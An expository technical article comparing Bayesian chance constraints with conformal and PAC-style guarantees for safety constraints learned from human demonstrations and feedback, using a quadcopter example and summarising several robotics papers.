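# Conformal and PAC-style alternatives to Bayesian chance constraints on learned safety constraints

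## Learned constraints and what a safety probability refers to

A planner is a program that chooses what a robot, vehicle or software agent does next by searching for actions that score well on an objective and satisfy a set of constraints. In classical planning, an engineer specifies those constraints, such as where the walls are or how fast an arm may swing. Much recent work concerns unwritten constraints, which a system has to estimate from what people do or object to. The estimate may be wrong, so a planner that relies on it needs a bound on how often it will do what people wanted to rule out.

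The Bayesian way to get such a bound starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the constraints that might hold, and updates it on the data to give a posterior. The planner then accepts only plans that satisfy the constraint with, say, 95% posterior probability, which engineers call a chance constraint. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and co-authors introduced in 1999, and "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds need no prior, but both need data that resemble the cases the planner will meet. The claim that a plan is "95% safe" means something different under each of these methods.

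*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why a constraint may not be written down. It is hard to write equations for how a surgical robot should treat soft tissue that deforms under it. A policy that steers by camera may drop an object after certain images, which nobody can list in advance. Some constraints also depend on personal preference, such as how fast a person will let a quadcopter fly near them.

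What a system can learn about an unwritten constraint depends on the kind of data it gets. A person can demonstrate the task, and the system infers what the person was avoiding. Feldman and colleagues describe methods that look for the constraint under which the demonstrations are most likely, and others that infer the constraint by assuming the demonstrator acted optimally. The data for these methods include only safe behaviour. A person can also watch the system act and stop it when it becomes unsafe. These stop signals mark unsafe states directly, but each run yields at most one. Finally, a person can compare two outputs and pick the better one, as in the reinforcement learning from human feedback that developers use on language models. A fitted model turns these comparisons into a reward or a cost, but the comparisons only rank the outputs, so more information is needed to determine where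 in the ranking outputs become unacceptable.

The running example is a hypothetical quadcopter that flies past people indoors. In each situation x (the width of the hall, who is standing in it), the true constraint is the speed y above which the person nearby would want the flight stopped. A regression model fitted to past flights predicts this limit as f(x), which is the learned constraint. If f(x) is 2.0 metres per second, the planner flies at 1.9, and the real limit is 1.7, the plan satisfies the learned constraint but violates the true one. A planner with a flawless optimiser would never violate the learned constraint but could still violate the true one on every flight, and simulation against f would never reveal this.

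Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the environment determines which actions are feasible, which no tuning parameter can change. A statistician can instead adjust the margin between the learned constraint and the plan. The methods differ in the probability they attach to that margin.

### Three readings of "95% safe"

In the Bayesian reading the data stay fixed and the constraint is random. Writing v for the planned speed and Y for the unknown limit in this hall, the planner requires

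Pr(Y ≥ v | data) ≥ 0.95.

This is a statement about the flight at hand, which is what an operator would most want, but it depends on the prior and on the model of how the data arise from the constraint. If the prior gives too little weight to timid people, the 95% may not match any observable frequency.

A conformal statement treats the true constraint as fixed and unknown, and chance enters through sampling. Somebody draws a calibration set, meaning labelled cases for setting the margin, and then a new case turns up. The probability runs over both draws together:

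Pr(the margin suffices in the new case) ≥ 0.95, over calibration set and new case.

Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee because it holds on average over the random draws of both the data and the new case. A PAC guarantee treats the two draws separately. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the resulting margin has an error rate of at most α on new cases. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at most one data set in a hundred leads to a margin that fails on more than 5% of new cases.

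Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, use a bet to show that a conformal guarantee is much weaker than a probability for the case at hand. Before anyone has seen the data, it is safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% conformal prediction will be right, but the person offering the bet may want to withdraw once the data are in. Suppose the task is to label a state "safe" or "unsafe" and the method returns a set of labels. If the set contains both labels, it is certainly right, and if it contains neither, it is certainly wrong. Both outcomes are consistent with the procedure being right 95% of the time, so the 95% describes the procedure and can't be used as the probability that a particular set is right.

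A Bayesian could object that a planner only ever faces particular cases, so it needs a probability for each case rather than for the procedure. Shafer and Vovk partly agree, but they also show that conformal prediction can make use of a prior. A statistician can build the predictor from the prior and then let the conformal step set the margin. The margins are narrow if the prior is good and wide if it is bad, but the coverage guarantee holds either way because it doesn't depend on the prior.

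### The conformal threshold

Conformal prediction needs a score that measures how badly a case fits the model. For the quadcopter, a sensible score is s = f(x) − y, the amount by which the model overestimates the speed limit, because an underestimate slows the flight but doesn't make it unsafe. If a threshold q is at least the new case's score, the true limit is at least f(x) − q, and flying at or below that speed is acceptable. The prediction set consists of all limits from f(x) − q upwards, and coverage is the probability that this set contains the true limit.

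We can compute q because we assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. Shafer and Vovk give the example of two tosses of a coin that is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of heads. One toss carries information about the other, yet heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability 0.09. Exchangeability fails when the new case comes from a different distribution, for instance because a new policy leads the quadcopter into halls that it used to avoid (policy-induced shift).

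If the n calibration scores and the new case's score are exchangeable, and we assume for simplicity that there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that its rank is k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1).

The planner does not know the new score, so it cannot compute that ranking and has to work with the n old scores alone. That turns out to be enough. If the new score lies at or below the k-th smallest old score, then at most k − 1 old scores lie beneath it, and its rank among all n + 1 is at most k. If its rank is at most k, then at most k − 1 old scores lie beneath it, so the k-th smallest old score cannot be one of them. The two conditions are the same event, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the replacement lemma. Hence

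Pr(new score ≤ k-th smallest old score) = k/(n + 1).

The smallest k that makes the right-hand side at least 1 − α is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The kth smallest score for this k is called the conformal threshold, or conformal quantile. Coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties. Ties change the equality to "at least", so they can only raise coverage.

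The argument does not depend on the distribution of the scores or the quality of f. The "+1" matters when there are few scores. With ten scores and α = 0.1, omitting it means taking the ninth smallest score instead of the tenth, which gives coverage of 9/11, about 82%. With eight scores, the rule requires the ninth smallest, so there is no finite threshold. The method then returns every possible limit, and the quadcopter has to stay on the ground. For a tolerance of one violation in a thousand, a finite threshold requires at least 999 scores.

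The proof requires that the old scores and the new one arise in the same way, which is why calibration usually needs held-out data. A model tends to fit its training cases better than new ones. Its errors on the training flights are then too small, so the threshold is too low and the new score exceeds it with probability greater than α. Split conformal prediction avoids this by fitting f on one part of the data and computing the scores on the other part, which had no influence on f. Vovk calls this version inductive conformal prediction.

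The separation is easy to break by accident. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone compares two fitted models on one calibration set and keeps the one with the lower error. The coverage guarantee then no longer holds, even if all the cases are exchangeable. A planner can lead to the same mistake on a larger scale because it works by comparing options. Prinster and colleagues note that conformal sets can be valid for any fixed policy but lose their coverage once someone uses them to choose the policy.

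Full conformal prediction, the older form, fits the model on all the data without holding any out for calibration. For each candidate value of the unknown limit, it adds the new situation with that value to the data, refits the model on all n + 1 cases and computes all n + 1 scores. The prediction set consists of the candidates for which the new case's score is among the lowest ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. When the candidate is the true value, the model has treated the new case exactly as it treated the others, so the scores are exchangeable and the rank argument applies. This requires a fitting method that ignores the order of the data.

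Full conformal prediction requires a refit for every candidate value, which is infeasible for most large models. It helps when data are scarce. Feldman and colleagues work with as few as 25 unsafe states. Using half of them for fitting would leave a dozen scores, which could support coverage of at most 12/13, about 92%, whereas all 25 can support 95%. They therefore use the full version, with a score simple enough to need no refitting.

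### The luck of one calibration set

The marginal guarantee averages over calibration sets, but an operator has only one. Suppose the operator has recorded the true limit in 99 held-out situations and wants α = 0.1. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, since ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. If that score is 0.4 metres per second, the quadcopter flies at 1.6 or below where the model predicts a limit of 2.0. The marginal guarantee does not determine how often a speed cap set from these particular 99 scores will exceed the true limit.

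If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the realised coverage has a known distribution. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the scores, so that F(q) is the share of new cases whose score is at most q. The realised coverage is F evaluated at the k-th smallest calibration score. Applying F to the n calibration scores turns them into independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of those follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With n = 99 and k = 90 this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90, matching the marginal guarantee, and a standard deviation of about 0.03.

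Coverage of 0.87 would therefore not be unusual. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 0.90, and about 6% give coverage below 0.85. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the marginal guarantee as controlling only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. The frequency of bad calibration sets depends on the lower tail of that distribution.

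A PAC guarantee controls that tail directly. To get coverage of at least 0.90 with 95% confidence, the operator moves up the list of scores until at most 5% of the Beta distribution's mass lies below 0.90.

| Threshold | Distribution of realised coverage | Mean coverage | Chance of coverage below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th smallest score | Beta(90, 10) | 0.90 | 46% |
| 94th smallest score | Beta(94, 6) | 0.94 | 6% |
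| 95th smallest score | Beta(95, 5) | 0.95 | 2.5% |

The 94th smallest score falls just short of the stricter guarantee, and the 95th meets it. If the 95th is 0.6 metres per second, the quadcopter must slow from 1.6 to 1.4 metres per second. In practice, the two guarantees differ only in that the stricter one sets its threshold five places higher among the same scores, which makes the quadcopter more cautious.

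Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction has this PAC property for independent data, and gave a shortcut that avoids the Beta distribution. The shortcut runs the ordinary method at a stricter error level, α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). It is crude because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its mean. With 99 scores and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.123, which exceeds the allowed error level α = 0.1, so the shortcut gives no usable result. It needs about 150 scores to work at all, while the exact calculation, which Vovk also gives, can work with 29.

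Both forms are in current use. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which concerns estimating the states a system can reach, uses the inverse of the Beta distribution to calculate how large a calibration set must be. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses the Hoeffding correction. It seeks a PAC guarantee because the controller keeps a single calibration set for as long as it runs.

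That reason seems right for most planners. In the setting Shafer and Vovk had in mind, the true label arrives after every prediction and joins the data before the next one, and they show that the long-run share of errors then stays at about α or below. Errors don't average out this way for a planner with a frozen threshold. If an unlucky calibration set produced a poor threshold, the planner uses it for every decision until somebody recalibrates.

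The PAC version requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones, because the quantiles of an exchangeable sample may not be close to the true ones. It can also fail for full conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score function for which full conformal prediction meets its marginal guarantee but covers no new cases on close to a fraction α of data sets. The construction is artificial and ordinary scores may behave much better, but users of the full method cannot assume that coverage follows the Beta distribution.

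### Why one particular state has no guarantee

A coverage guarantee applies to a particular population of cases. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that may spill a bottle, with a fallback controller that takes over when a spill looks likely. The calibration set consists only of unsafe runs, with one score for the stretch of action that led to each spill, so the conformal probability is the share of spills that trigger the fallback. This can differ widely from the probability that an action is safe when the fallback is not triggered. Calibration fixes the trigger's miss rate, but the probability of safety also depends on how often spills occur, which depends on the policy. If one run in five would end in a spill and the trigger misses one spill in ten, then 2% of runs spill without warning. If half the runs would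 end in a spill, 5% spill without warning, even though the trigger and its guarantee are the same.

Even within the right population, errors can be concentrated in one subgroup. Vovk imagines a predictor with an error rate of 5% overall, but 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with the overall figure. Similarly, the quadcopter's margin might be ample in open halls but too small in every narrow corridor. If there are only a few kinds of place, the remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each from its own scores. Each kind then has its own guarantee, but each needs enough scores, at least nine for α = 0.1. The same method works for labels. Calibrating only on unsafe cases controls the rate at which a system passes them as safe, which matters more to most operators than the rate of false alarms.

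When states vary continuously, we cannot keep dividing them until each has its own valid threshold, unless we make further assumptions. For any state x and any limit y, however low, there could be a world identical to the real one except that, with some minute probability, the next flight takes place in exactly state x and the limit there is exactly y. Ninety-nine calibration flights would almost never include that event, so the data would look the same in both worlds. A method that is valid for each state under every distribution must include y in its set at x in the altered world, with probability at least 1 − α. Since it receives the same data in the real world, it must do so there too. This holds for every x and y, so the method cannot reliably rule out even very low limits at any state.

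Vovk proved a theorem of this kind, building on a lemma of Lei and Wasserman, and Angelopoulos and colleagues stress how broadly it applies. No method can give tight sets when the distribution is smooth and wide ones when it is not, because requiring validity for each state under all distributions makes the sets useless under every continuous distribution. The argument also applies to a limit of zero, so a speed cap for the quadcopter that is valid in each separate situation would have to be zero at least nine times in ten.

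A guarantee for a single state thus has to come from an assumption that links it to other states. For example, Vovk mentions that useful sets with the right coverage at each point exist if the data follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. A Gaussian process posterior links the limit in one hall to the limits in similar halls through a prior on how quickly the limit can change between halls. It yields a probability for this hall on this flight, but the accuracy of that probability depends on the prior.

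## Chance-constrained planning with a Gaussian process learned from demonstrations

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. It is defined by a mean function and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the values at any two points. Conditioning on data gives a posterior with a mean and standard deviation at each state, so a planner can compute the probability that the state it is about to enter satisfies the constraint. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) obtains such a posterior from demonstrations alone.

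The true constraint is a function g that is at most zero at safe states and positive at unsafe ones. The method must learn g, but everything else about the demonstrator's problem is given: the cost the demonstrator minimises (such as path length), how the robot moves, and the limits on its controls. Each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to it would lower the cost without breaking a constraint.

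### How a detour reveals a constraint

Suppose a robot moves across a plane from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps, and the cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. The midpoint (1, 0) minimizes the cost, but the demonstrator goes through (1, 1). The gradient of the cost at (1, 1) is (0, 4), so moving the midpoint down slightly would reduce the cost. An optimal demonstrator would have done so unless a safety constraint prevented it. The point (1, 1) must therefore lie on the boundary of the safe region, with the unsafe region directly below it.

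The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which local optima of constrained problems satisfy under mild assumptions, turn this into a general test. At each time step they require

∇c + (terms for the known constraints) + λ∇g = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg = 0.

Here c is the cost, and λ is a multiplier that measures how strongly the unknown constraint keeps the path from a lower-cost one. Because λg = 0, λ can be positive only where the constraint is tight (g = 0). For each time step, the learner sets λ to zero and solves a linear program to check whether the known constraints alone can balance the cost gradient. If they can't, λ must be positive and the demonstration touches the boundary there. In the example, there are no known constraints to balance (0, 4), so the unknown constraint is tight at (1, 1).

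The terms for the known constraints matter because robots also swerve for other reasons. In one experiment, a car's path curved only because the car could not turn any faster, and the test correctly found no contact with the unknown constraint. The test can also miss real contact. A robot that drives straight along a flat wall would gain nothing by crossing it, so its path looks the same as it would without the wall. At such points, the demonstration shows only that g ≤ 0.

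The same equation gives the direction of the gradient of g but not its length. In the example, λ∇g must equal (0, −4), which fits λ = 4 with ∇g = (0, −1) as well as λ = 1 with ∇g = (0, −4). Chou and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout and solve for the gradient, so the length they recover is arbitrary. If known constraints are active at the same time, several directions may fit. The learner therefore solves two further optimisation problems to look for an alternative direction, and discards any point where it finds one.

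### From boundary points to a probability

Each remaining point supplies a value (g = 0) and a gradient. The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so the learner can condition on both. It chooses the kernel's parameters to make these data likely, with a penalty if the resulting posterior leaves the safety of any demonstrated state in doubt.

At a new state, the posterior for g is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Φ denotes the standard normal distribution function, the probability that the state is safe is

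Pr(g ≤ 0) = Φ(−μ/σ).

To keep the probability of violation at or below α, this has to be at least 1 − α. Let z be the value for which Φ(z) = 1 − α. The requirement becomes −μ/σ ≥ z, or

μ + zσ ≤ 0.

For a 5% limit, z is 1.645. A state with μ = −0.5 and σ = 0.3 barely passes, because −0.5 + 1.645 × 0.3 is about −0.007. If the true standard deviation is 0.6, the violation probability at the same state is Φ(−0.83), about 20%.

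This rule covers one state, but a plan contains many. If each of 20 steps carries a 5% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 64%. The simplest remedy is the union bound, by which the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities. Dividing a total of 5% equally among the steps allows 0.25% per step, which raises z to 2.81. With σ = 0.3, the mean must be −0.84 or lower, so the state above no longer passes.

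The union bound holds whatever the correlation between the steps, but it is too conservative when they are strongly correlated, and neighbouring states do tend to be safe or unsafe together. If the correlation were perfect, a 5% risk at each step would also be a 5% risk for the whole plan, and z = 1.645 would be enough. Chou and colleagues avoid this conservatism by computing the joint probability that all the states are safe. Their planner grows a tree of reachable states from the start. Before it adds a state, it collects all K states on the path from the root, takes their joint K-dimensional Gaussian from the posterior, and integrates it over the region where every value of g is at most zero. It adds the state only if the result is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk allowed for the whole trajectory.

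This calculation doesn't require the new plan to resemble the demonstrations, so a change of policy doesn't break it the way it breaks exchangeability. However, a planner may still tend to choose states where the posterior is too optimistic.

### Experiments on a car, a quadrotor and an arm

Chou and colleagues tested the method in simulation on five constraints. In the hardest quadrotor task, 25 demonstrations show the quadrotor avoiding a tree-like obstacle made of three ellipsoids. The quadrotor's state has 12 dimensions, but the constraint depends only on the three position coordinates, so the Gaussian process has to learn a function of three variables.

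For each task, they counted the states that the learned constraint wrongly marks as safe or unsafe, first using the posterior mean alone (μ ≤ 0) and then adding margins of up to 2.33σ. The largest margin corresponds to a 1% limit on the probability of violation at each state. One comparison method covers the unsafe region with boxes.

| Task | Demonstrations | False safe, mean only | False safe, 2.33σ margin | False unsafe, mean only | False unsafe, 2.33σ margin | False safe, box method |
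|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup (2D) | 4 | 0.004% | 0.000% | 0.02% | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Car on hills | 9 | 1.74% | 0.04% | 0.42% | 66.3% | 5.9% |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 24 | 3.23% | 0.14% | 1.65% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor, tree | 25 | 0.59% | 0.000% | 0.73% | 37.8% | 14.9% |
| Three-link arm | 50 | 1.40% | 0.003% | 0.66% | 73.5% | 17.2% |

The box method is perfect on the two-box task, where it was given the correct number of boxes in advance. With six boxes and two hours to fit the tree, it missed the upper part. A neural network trained on the same boundary data did even worse on the tree, wrongly classifying 23.4% of states as safe, because it failed to fit the gradients.

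Keeping the false-safe rate low sacrifices much of the usable space. Far from the demonstrations σ is large, so the margin rules out most states, whether or not they are actually unsafe. Chou and colleagues see some benefit in this, because the plans stay near the data, but they also list it as a limitation. The planner constrains a joint probability instead of using the pointwise margin. With that probability set to at least 0.9, it found six plans around the tree, taking 90 seconds each on average, and five plans for the car at three minutes each. All eleven satisfied the true constraint.

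A conformal threshold at the 1% level would need at least 99 scores, and none of these tasks has more than 50 demonstrations. The Gaussian process can be fitted to a few dozen demonstrations without violations, which yield roughly a hundred boundary points. It also gives a probability for the particular state or plan being considered. But the user must assume that the true constraint is a draw from the chosen Gaussian process and that the demonstrator was optimal.

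### Posteriors over boxes and over penalties

A learner that knows the general form of the constraint can use the KKT conditions without a Gaussian process. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes the unsafe region by parameters θ, such as the edges of a box. Its algorithm repeatedly finds and removes the largest block of parameter values for which every demonstration is optimal, until no such values remain. The posterior is the prior restricted to the union of these blocks and normalized. With a uniform prior, the probability that a plan is safe is the fraction of the union's volume in which the plan is safe.

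In the detour example, suppose the obstacle is a box with its upper edge at height 1 and an uncertain lower edge. If the prior on the lower edge is uniform between −3 and 1, a path passing underneath at height −2 is safe with probability 75%. If the prior is uniform between −7 and 1, the same path is safe with probability 37.5%. The demonstration is the same in both cases, so it provides no evidence for one figure over the other.

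The likelihood also involves the assumption that a demonstration is equally probable under every θ that makes it optimal. This ignores how many locally optimal paths each constraint permits. If a demonstrator picks among the available paths, any given path is less likely under a constraint that permits many than under one that permits only that path.

A chance-constrained planner can still act when many constraints are consistent with the demonstrations, which is its advantage over a planner that must be safe under all of them. In a simulated maze with 30 unknown parameters and five demonstrations, a planner that avoided every possible obstacle had a cost of 6.29. The chance-based policy of Chou and colleagues, which uses a lidar sensor and switches to a prepared contingency plan when a passage turns out to be blocked, had an average cost of 1.28.

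In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) learn constraints from comparisons, so there is no optimal demonstration to differentiate. They ask a person to sort trajectories into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Their model adds unknown penalties to a known reward and gives each state feature a switch for whether it is a constraint. They assume a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory to another rises smoothly with the difference in reward. A sampling algorithm then explores the combinations of switches and penalties that explain the rankings.

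The known reward provides a scale, which rankings alone lack. The person also roughly estimates the gaps between groups, for example that the step from bad to very bad is four times the step from good to bad, and the experimenters tune the model's margins to match. In two simulated locomotion tasks, the robot had to stop short of a line at 8 or 10 units. The mean squared error in the line's inferred position was 0.07 and 0.20, compared with 70 and 103 for an earlier method that learned from demonstrations without rankings.

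These are errors in a point estimate. The algorithm samples from a posterior but returns only the most probable parameters, and Papadimitriou and Brown leave using the posterior for safety to future work. One could build a chance constraint from the share of samples under which a plan violates the learned constraint, but that share would probably be overconfident. A person who sorts 60 trajectories into each of three groups makes 180 judgements. The likelihood expands these into 10,800 pairwise comparisons and multiplies them as if they were independent, which makes the posterior much narrower than 180 judgements can justify.

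### Confidence as an input

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning alternates between training a policy under the current estimate of the constraint and revising the estimate to make the expert's trajectories more likely. Earlier versions that learned a distribution over constraints used its mean. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with a probability λ that the user chooses in advance.

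For a trajectory τ, let φ(τ) be the fraction of people who would judge it safe. The learner represents its uncertainty about φ by a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of evidence for and against safety. A neural network computes these counts by comparing τ with every expert trajectory. The learner then takes the 1 − λ quantile, which φ exceeds with probability λ under the Beta distribution. At λ = 90%, this quantile is 0.77 for Beta(9, 1) and 0.86 for Beta(90, 10), which has the same mean but ten times the evidence. More demonstrations should therefore lead to a looser constraint at the same confidence. If the policy's reward is still too low, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower λ.

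The network learns the counts by raising the likelihood of the expert trajectories, not by applying Bayes' rule to a stated prior. That likelihood already contains the 1 − λ quantile, so training for 90% confidence produces a different distribution from training for 70%, rather than a different quantile of the same posterior. Experiments, but no theorem, support a link between the requested confidence and the true constraint.

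With the requested confidence λ at 70%, the violation rate in training fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks. The exception was a pendulum task in which the reward rises as the agent moves towards the forbidden region, and none of the methods did well on it. In a walking task with λ at 80%, violation rates were below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 expert trajectories, and rates fell as λ rose from 30% to 90%.

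These results support the claim less strongly than they appear to. If the learned constraint is strict enough in 70% of training runs, and each policy obeys its learned constraint, violations can occur in at most 30% of runs. But a constraint that is slightly too loose in every run could also produce violations on fewer than 30% of trajectories, so a low violation rate doesn't establish the claim.

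Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also report expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, on 500 simulated trajectories, half of them feasible. Their method had a lower error than an earlier Bayesian-style method in four tasks and a similar one on the pendulum. This measures whether the network recognises feasible trajectories in that balanced set, but not how often the whole constraint is strict enough, which λ is supposed to control. They acknowledge that there is no way to guarantee that the policy will respect the true constraint, and that the method assumes infallible experts.

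### When the model is wrong

The KKT-based methods depend heavily on the demonstrator's optimality. Suppose the true boundary in the detour example is at height 1. A cautious demonstrator who passes at 1.2 leads the learner to place the boundary at 1.2, which makes its plans somewhat less efficient. A careless one who passes at 0.8 has entered the unsafe region, but the learner records 0.8 as a safe boundary point, and its uncertainty is lowest there. If the demonstrator swerved to avoid a puddle and the cost function doesn't account for puddles, the learner infers an obstacle that doesn't exist.

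Chou and colleagues note that real demonstrations are often not exactly optimal, and suggest lowering the confidence in boundary data when the demonstrator may be suboptimal. The 2020 method already tolerates approximate optimality by turning most of the KKT conditions into penalties. Chou and colleagues tested it on a robot arm using demonstrations people gave in virtual reality, and the arm behaved much as it had with synthetic ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task with two demonstrations and doesn't test the stated probabilities.

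The kernel can also be wrong. The experiments use a kernel that favours smooth functions, with a length-scale ℓ that determines how quickly g can vary. At a small distance d from a noise-free boundary point, σ grows in proportion to d/ℓ if the data include only the value of g there, and to (d/ℓ)² if they also include its gradient. If ℓ is twice as large as it should be, σ is too small by a factor of two in the first case and four in the second. In the earlier example, a factor of two raised the risk from 5% to 20%, and a factor of four would raise it to 34%. For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the data lie but not on the values observed there, so surprising values can increase σ only by changing the fitted parameters.

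Setting λ to 1 also makes the gradient lengths arbitrary. This leaves the boundary in place but changes how steeply the fitted g falls inside the safe region, which affects the safety probability. If the true multipliers were all equal, the error would cancel because σ would scale by the same factor. But they differ from point to point, so the planner may be too confident near some boundary points and too cautious near others.

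The quadrotor task with two boxes has sharp corners, which this kernel represents poorly, and it has the highest false-safe rate of the five tasks when the mean is used alone. The percentages may be shares of all tested states. In that case, at least 10.9% of states are unsafe, because the neural network wrongly passed that many. The Gaussian process with a 2.33σ margin wrongly rejected another 87.2%, so it accepted at most about 2% of all states. The 0.14% that were falsely safe make up at least 6% of those accepted, although the margin is meant to keep the risk at each state below 1%. If the percentages are instead shares of the accepted states, the rate is well within the limit. In both cases, errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so one map is weak evidence of average calibration.

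The eleven successful plans don't establish that the 90% safety probability holds. Even if they were independent, a planner whose plans were only 80% safe would succeed eleven times in a row about 9% of the time. They aren't independent, since six concern one tree and five concern one terrain. The 90% is a probability over possible constraints, so testing it would require many different true constraints.

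In 2020, Chou and colleagues tested whether predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies for a simulated quadrotor with an uncertain payload and an uncertain obstacle. The first plan was safe under 69% of the consistent constraints, and each contingency plan had a similar figure. Together, these figures predict how often the quadrotor will have to switch plans. Over 500,000 simulated trials, the observed frequencies closely matched the predictions. The policy averaged 0.54 violations, compared with 9.1 for a planner that avoided only the regions known to be unsafe. But the experimenters drew the true constraints uniformly from the consistent set, which is the same distribution as the planner's belief. The match shows that the planner computes its probabilities correctly under the prior, and any other prior would have produced a match too if the experimenters had also drawn the test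 constraints from it.

In their arm experiment, the robot hit an obstacle that its prior had ruled out. Two demonstrations near a storage rack were consistent with a single box, and the belief covered only single boxes. The arm swung wide of the uncertain region and hit a second box on a lower shelf. After the contact, no single box could explain the data, so the method switched to a two-box model, replanned and reached the goal.

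## PAC and conformal guarantees when only demonstrations are available

The arm hit the second box because its prior allowed for only one. Dropping the prior avoids that mistake, but a conformal threshold can't simply replace it, because conformal scores compare the model's predictions with the true limits, which demonstrations don't provide. If a pilot flies the quadcopter past 99 people without a complaint, the flights give 99 acceptable speeds but no speed limits to compare with the predictions.

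A statistician can still calibrate on demonstrations by modelling how a pilot flies, scoring how unusual each held-out flight is, and using the conformal threshold to build a set that contains the pilot's next flight with 95% probability. This controls how often the system rejects safe behaviour but not how much unsafe behaviour it accepts, since a set containing every possible flight would also meet the guarantee. To bound violations from safe data alone, a method needs an assumption that connects what demonstrators did to what they had to avoid.

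### A game between policies and constraints

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer safety constraints from the reward that experts forgo. If a kitchen robot could clear a table faster by breaking a few plates, but experts never do so, they are probably obeying a rule against it. The learner knows the reward for each task and has a set of candidate constraints, each a cost function on states and actions. The paper assumes that this set contains the true constraint c*.

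The learning procedure is a game between two algorithms. For each task, the policy player computes the highest-reward policy whose expected total cost under the current candidate constraint is at most zero. The constraint player then considers the candidates under which all the experts are safe, and picks the one that assigns the highest cost, relative to the experts, to the policies computed so far. The two steps repeat with the new constraint.

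This gives a guarantee without any labelled violations. Suppose the constraint player does well, so that no fixed candidate would have assigned the policies much more cost over all rounds than the candidates it picked. The policies satisfied each round's candidate, so the picked candidates assigned them little cost. Every fixed candidate must then have assigned them little cost, including the unknown c*. Averaged over rounds, the policies therefore incur little more true cost than the experts.

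Kim and colleagues conclude that at least one round produced a good constraint. Without labels, nobody can tell which one, but a system could pick a round at random and follow its policy, because the bound holds for the average across rounds.

With a single task, the constraint player can do well by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues show this with a simulated four-legged robot that can walk through the walls of a maze but is penalized for it. A network trained on one goal learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them also failed, but a network trained on all ten tasks together recovered approximately the right walls.

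### How many tasks the bound needs

The step to new tasks assumes that tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution. For a candidate c, the payoff on a task is the expected cost, under c, of the policy the learner computes from c, minus the expert's expected cost. The learner sees the average payoff over K tasks but needs the average over all tasks. If each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, the payoff lies between −T and T, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

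Pr(observed average is off by at least ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Kε²/(2T)²).

For one candidate fixed in advance, a horizon of 10 and a tolerance of 2, the learner needs 185 tasks to be 95% confident. But the learner picks its candidates after seeing the data, which is the same kind of selection that invalidates a conformal threshold. The union bound allows for this by requiring accurate estimates for all candidates at once. With N candidates, the failure probability is at most N times as large, and setting it equal to δ gives

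K ≥ (2T)²/(2ε²) × ln(2N/δ).

For 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, this is 50 × 10.6, or about 530 tasks. A million candidates would need 876, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of N. (PAC-Bayes bounds replace this uniform term with one that depends on the predictor.) The tolerance matters far more. Halving it from 2 to 1 raises the number for 1,000 candidates to about 2,120. Kim and colleagues also define costs as lying between −1 and 1, which doubles the range of the payoff and would likewise require about 2,120 tasks at the original tolerance of 2.

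This bound holds under policy-induced shift, unlike a conformal threshold. The payoff for each candidate is computed with the policy the learner would follow under that candidate, so the average includes any change in the states the learner visits. The bound holds only if the distribution of tasks, the dynamics and the planning algorithm stay the same.

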